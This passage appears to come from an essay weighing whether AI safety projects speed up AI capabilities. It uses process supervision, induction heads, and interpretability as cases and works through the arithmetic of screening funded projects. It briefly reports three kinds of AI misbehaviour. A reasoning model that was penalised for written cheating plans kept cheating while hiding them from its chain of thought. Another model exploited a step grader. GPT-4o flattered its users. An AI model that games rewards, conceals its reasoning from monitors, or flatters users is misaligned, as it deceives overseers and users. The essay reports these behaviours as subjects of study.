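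Process supervision is the easiest of the three cases to screen. The problems came from MATH, one of the 12 benchmarks that Ren and colleagues later used to measure general ability, so the measure of success was a capabilities score. They cite process supervision as an example of how oversight research has drifted towards mathematics scores.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, followed about a year later, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. They were a large advance in general capabilities, but it is doubtful that step-by-step supervision led to them, although the timing seems to support the warnings. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its R1 model mainly by rewarding correct final answers. It had also tried grading individual steps but gave up, partly because steps are hard to define and partly because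 the model learned to exploit the grader.

OpenAI has not published o1's training method in similar detail. Several people who worked on *Let's Verify Step by Step*, including Hunter Lightman and Karl Cobbe, went on to work on o1, so what they learned from the paper may have contributed to it. But OpenAI would probably have assigned them to reasoning even if no one had called the earlier project safety research. A screener who rejected the paper would have been right that it improved reasoning, but might have delayed reasoning models very little.

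The safety benefit has not held up as its supporters expected either. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a reasoning model for writing down plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Bowen Baker, who had worked on the 2023 paper, led that study. Many safety researchers now advise developers against training directly on a model's chain of thought, so that people can still check it for signs of trouble. Grading whether a mathematical step is correct is milder than punishing bad intentions, and the finding doesn't refute the 2023 argument. It does mean that the screeners were looking only at the gain in capabilities, which they could predict fairly confidently, and not at the less certain gain in safety.

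### Induction heads

By contrast, hardly any screen would have flagged Anthropic's work on induction heads, the components that continue a repeated pattern. The work described existing models and offered no training method, and the 2022 ratings raised no concerns about transparency research. Only a screener who imagined how a designer of new models might use the finding could have foreseen the result.

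H3 appeared in December 2022 and came out of work on state space models, which read a text in order and carry forward a compressed memory of it instead of comparing every word with every other. These models needed little compute on long texts but were poor at language. The H3 team drew on safety research into induction heads to write small artificial tasks that resembled what those heads do, such as recalling what followed a symbol the last time it appeared. Existing state space models failed these tasks, which showed the team what was missing, so they designed a layer that could pass. The Hyena design built on H3.

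It is less clear what would have happened without the interpretability work. H3 is a state space model, and such models for long sequences go back at least to a 2020 method called HiPPO. Their designers already knew that the models lagged behind attention on language and were looking for the reason. Copying an earlier passage is a fairly natural ability to test. The interpretability work may have saved them some months, but nobody has tried to estimate how many.

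The claim that this line of research had contributed nothing to the best models was reasonable in 2023 but is harder to defend now. Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, later created Mamba with Albert Gu at the end of 2023. IBM and Nvidia have since released language models that combine Mamba-style layers with a smaller number of attention layers, mainly to save memory and computing on long texts. Evo 2, a large biological model from 2025, uses a descendant of Hyena to process DNA sequences. The developers of the strongest commercial models don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether those models contain anything similar.

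Efficiency is on the list of general capabilities, so this is an externality that the screens would have missed. It seems modest so far, because most of the credit for Mamba belongs to people who were trying to build better models, and the hybrid models still use some attention layers.

### Is transparency research nearly harmless?

Hendrycks said in 2023 that he couldn't name a state-of-the-art model that owed its gain in accuracy to interpretability research. Others who agreed challenged critics to name one substantial advance in which transparency research had been decisive, and said the field had almost no side effects on capabilities.

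*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Christopher Potts, August 2025) contains several candidates. The oldest and strongest dates from 2013, nine years before the ratings, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see which parts of a picture a classifier responds to. They found faults in the early layers of the leading design and corrected them to get a state-of-the-art ImageNet classifier. More recently, researchers found that image models were using unimportant patches of a picture as scratch space. The models improved when the researchers gave them a few spare slots, called register tokens.

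Potts also mentions research on attention sinks, which occur in some language models when a large share of attention goes to the first word of a text, whatever that word is. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team used an analysis of attention sinks to redesign attention and released a model that uses the new design.

These examples are consistent with the claim that interpretability is nearly harmless only if interpretability is defined narrowly. Hendrycks excludes work on scaling laws and notes that findings which explain part of a model's behaviour often belong to "science of ML" instead. If people reclassify each successful example this way afterwards, no evidence can count against the claim. Potts's definition, by contrast, is too broad. He says that every major innovation comes from extensive analysis, which would make interpretability responsible for nearly everything.

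A fairer test would classify projects by what their researchers set out to do. By that test, register tokens and the Qwen work are mostly capabilities research that used interpretability tools. Induction heads are the one prominent case here in which research aimed at understanding models for safety contributed to new designs. A language model sorted the papers at three large machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 and put 657 under interpretability as a safety topic. Even if ten cases like H3 went unnoticed, they would be only 1.5 percent of those papers.

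That low rate is less reassuring than it looks. One participant in the 2023 debate over H3 observed that because so few changes to model design last, each failure is weak evidence, while a single lasting change could matter a great deal. The best-known changes that lasted, such as attention and improved ways of marking word positions, are in almost every current language model.

To count as differentially good for safety, a field must improve safety as well as have low externalities. Potts, an interpretability enthusiast, says he has no success story to offer of interpretability improving safety. His example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree in 2025. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without help from interpretability tools. If a field has done little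 for either capabilities or safety, its record doesn't show which it will help more once it begins to work.

### What a warning is worth

Even a good screen will produce mostly false alarms if large externalities are rare. Suppose a funder screens 200 safety projects, of which 10 would have a large capabilities externality. The screen catches 6 of the 10 and wrongly flags 38 of the other 190.

| | Large externality | No large externality | Total |
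|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 38 | 44 |
| Passed | 4 | 152 | 156 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Only 6 of the 44 flags are right, or 14 percent, so a flag alone is not enough to conclude that a project has a large externality. The screen is still much better than guessing. Flagging 44 projects at random would catch about two of the ten projects with large externalities on average, and six or more only about 1 percent of the time. A flag raises the probability of a large externality from 5 to 14 percent, and a pass lowers it to 2.6 percent.

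The right response to a flag depends on how much is lost when a harmless project is rejected. If each project is worth 10 units of safety, and each of the ten harmful ones also does *H* units of harm by speeding up AI, then rejecting all 44 flagged projects, six of which are harmful, loses 440 units of safety and prevents 6*H* units of harm. That is worthwhile only if *H* is above about 73, more than seven times a project's safety benefit. If the rejected teams move to neutral projects worth 7 units each, the loss is 132 units and *H* has to exceed 22.

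Reviewing each flagged project more closely is usually cheaper than rejecting them all. If the review costs 1 unit per project and correctly picks out the six, the funder spends 44 units, gives up 60, and comes out ahead once *H* exceeds about 17. Reviews are never that accurate, but they can miss a good deal and still beat outright rejection. The review could consist of the before-and-after tests on a small model, or a few questions to the engineers who would use the result.

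A calculation about single projects leaves out some of the harms of false alarms. Christiano worried that alignment researchers who avoided all such work might do hardly any engineering, and then struggle to implement their own proposals when it mattered. Rejecting 38 harmless projects would matter more if they were the ones that taught people to train large models. However, the finding that most safety papers don't need frontier models suggests that a funder would lose little by turning down projects whose main purpose is to build a stronger model.

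#### When a few projects do most of the harm

The 6 out of 10 catch rate can also mislead if harm is unevenly spread. Suppose the ten projects cause 1,000 units of harm in total, 700 from one project and the rest split equally among the other nine. Catching the largest project and five others prevents about 867 units, while catching six of the smaller ones prevents only 200. A screen equally likely to catch any of the ten would prevent 600 units on average, but the actual result would never be near 600.

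The three cases suggest that all the screens work best on projects that produce a reusable training method and a higher score, and worst on projects that produce an idea. Step-by-step supervision is an example of the first kind, though its own effect on later models may have been small.

A funder could reduce misses by lowering the threshold for a warning. Suppose a stricter screen catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 95 of the other projects. Fewer than 9 percent of its warnings would be right, and more than half of the portfolio would need a second look, at a cost of 104 units. That is worthwhile if a single project can do 700 units of harm, but not if the worst project does 30. Whether to screen strictly therefore depends largely on how much harm the worst project could do, and the guesses about human feedback, which range from a few days to a transformation of the whole field, vary too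 widely to settle that.

### Hindsight and missing records

People who already know about ChatGPT find it hard to judge how predictable it was. They remember the warnings that came true and forget the others. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared after ChatGPT, as did most of the criticism it answers, so both sides were reconstructing what a reasonable person would have thought in 2017 or 2020. Statements written before ChatGPT's release, such as Hendrycks and Mazeika's paragraph of June 2022, are much better evidence, but that paragraph is brief and gives no estimate of how large the externality would be.

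The bigger gap in the evidence is the projects that screeners persuaded teams to drop, because nobody finds out whether those projects would have sped up AI. Banks have the same problem with the loan applicants they reject, since they never see whether those people would have repaid. The public record therefore includes harmful projects that screeners missed or failed to stop, but hardly any projects that they stopped, rightly or wrongly. Both critics and defenders of screening can cite this gap. David Krueger gives one of the few first-hand reports, of watching other people carry out projects he had avoided. The work happened without him, but his report doesn't show how much difference it made.

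Better records would help, but slowly. A funder with complete information on all 200 projects in the example, including the rejected ones, would have seen the screen catch 6 of the 10 dangerous projects, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 26 to 88 percent for the true catch rate. False alarms are easier to measure because there are more of them. The screen flagged 38 of the 190 harmless projects, so the interval for the false alarm rate is roughly 15 to 26 percent. A few years of careful records could therefore show that a screen was wasting researchers' time long before they could show that it was catching dangerous projects.

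Researchers could run a cheaper test on existing work. They would choose a few hundred safety papers from 2019 to 2023, leaving out the famous ones, and ask reviewers to rate each paper's likely effect on general capabilities using only what was in it when it came out. A separate group would then trace which papers had influenced later model designs or training methods, and ask the people who built those models whether the influence was real, as people did with H3. The test would miss effects through sales, careers and company strategy. It would also include only projects that someone chose to carry out and publish, so it would still miss the judgements of the most cautious researchers.
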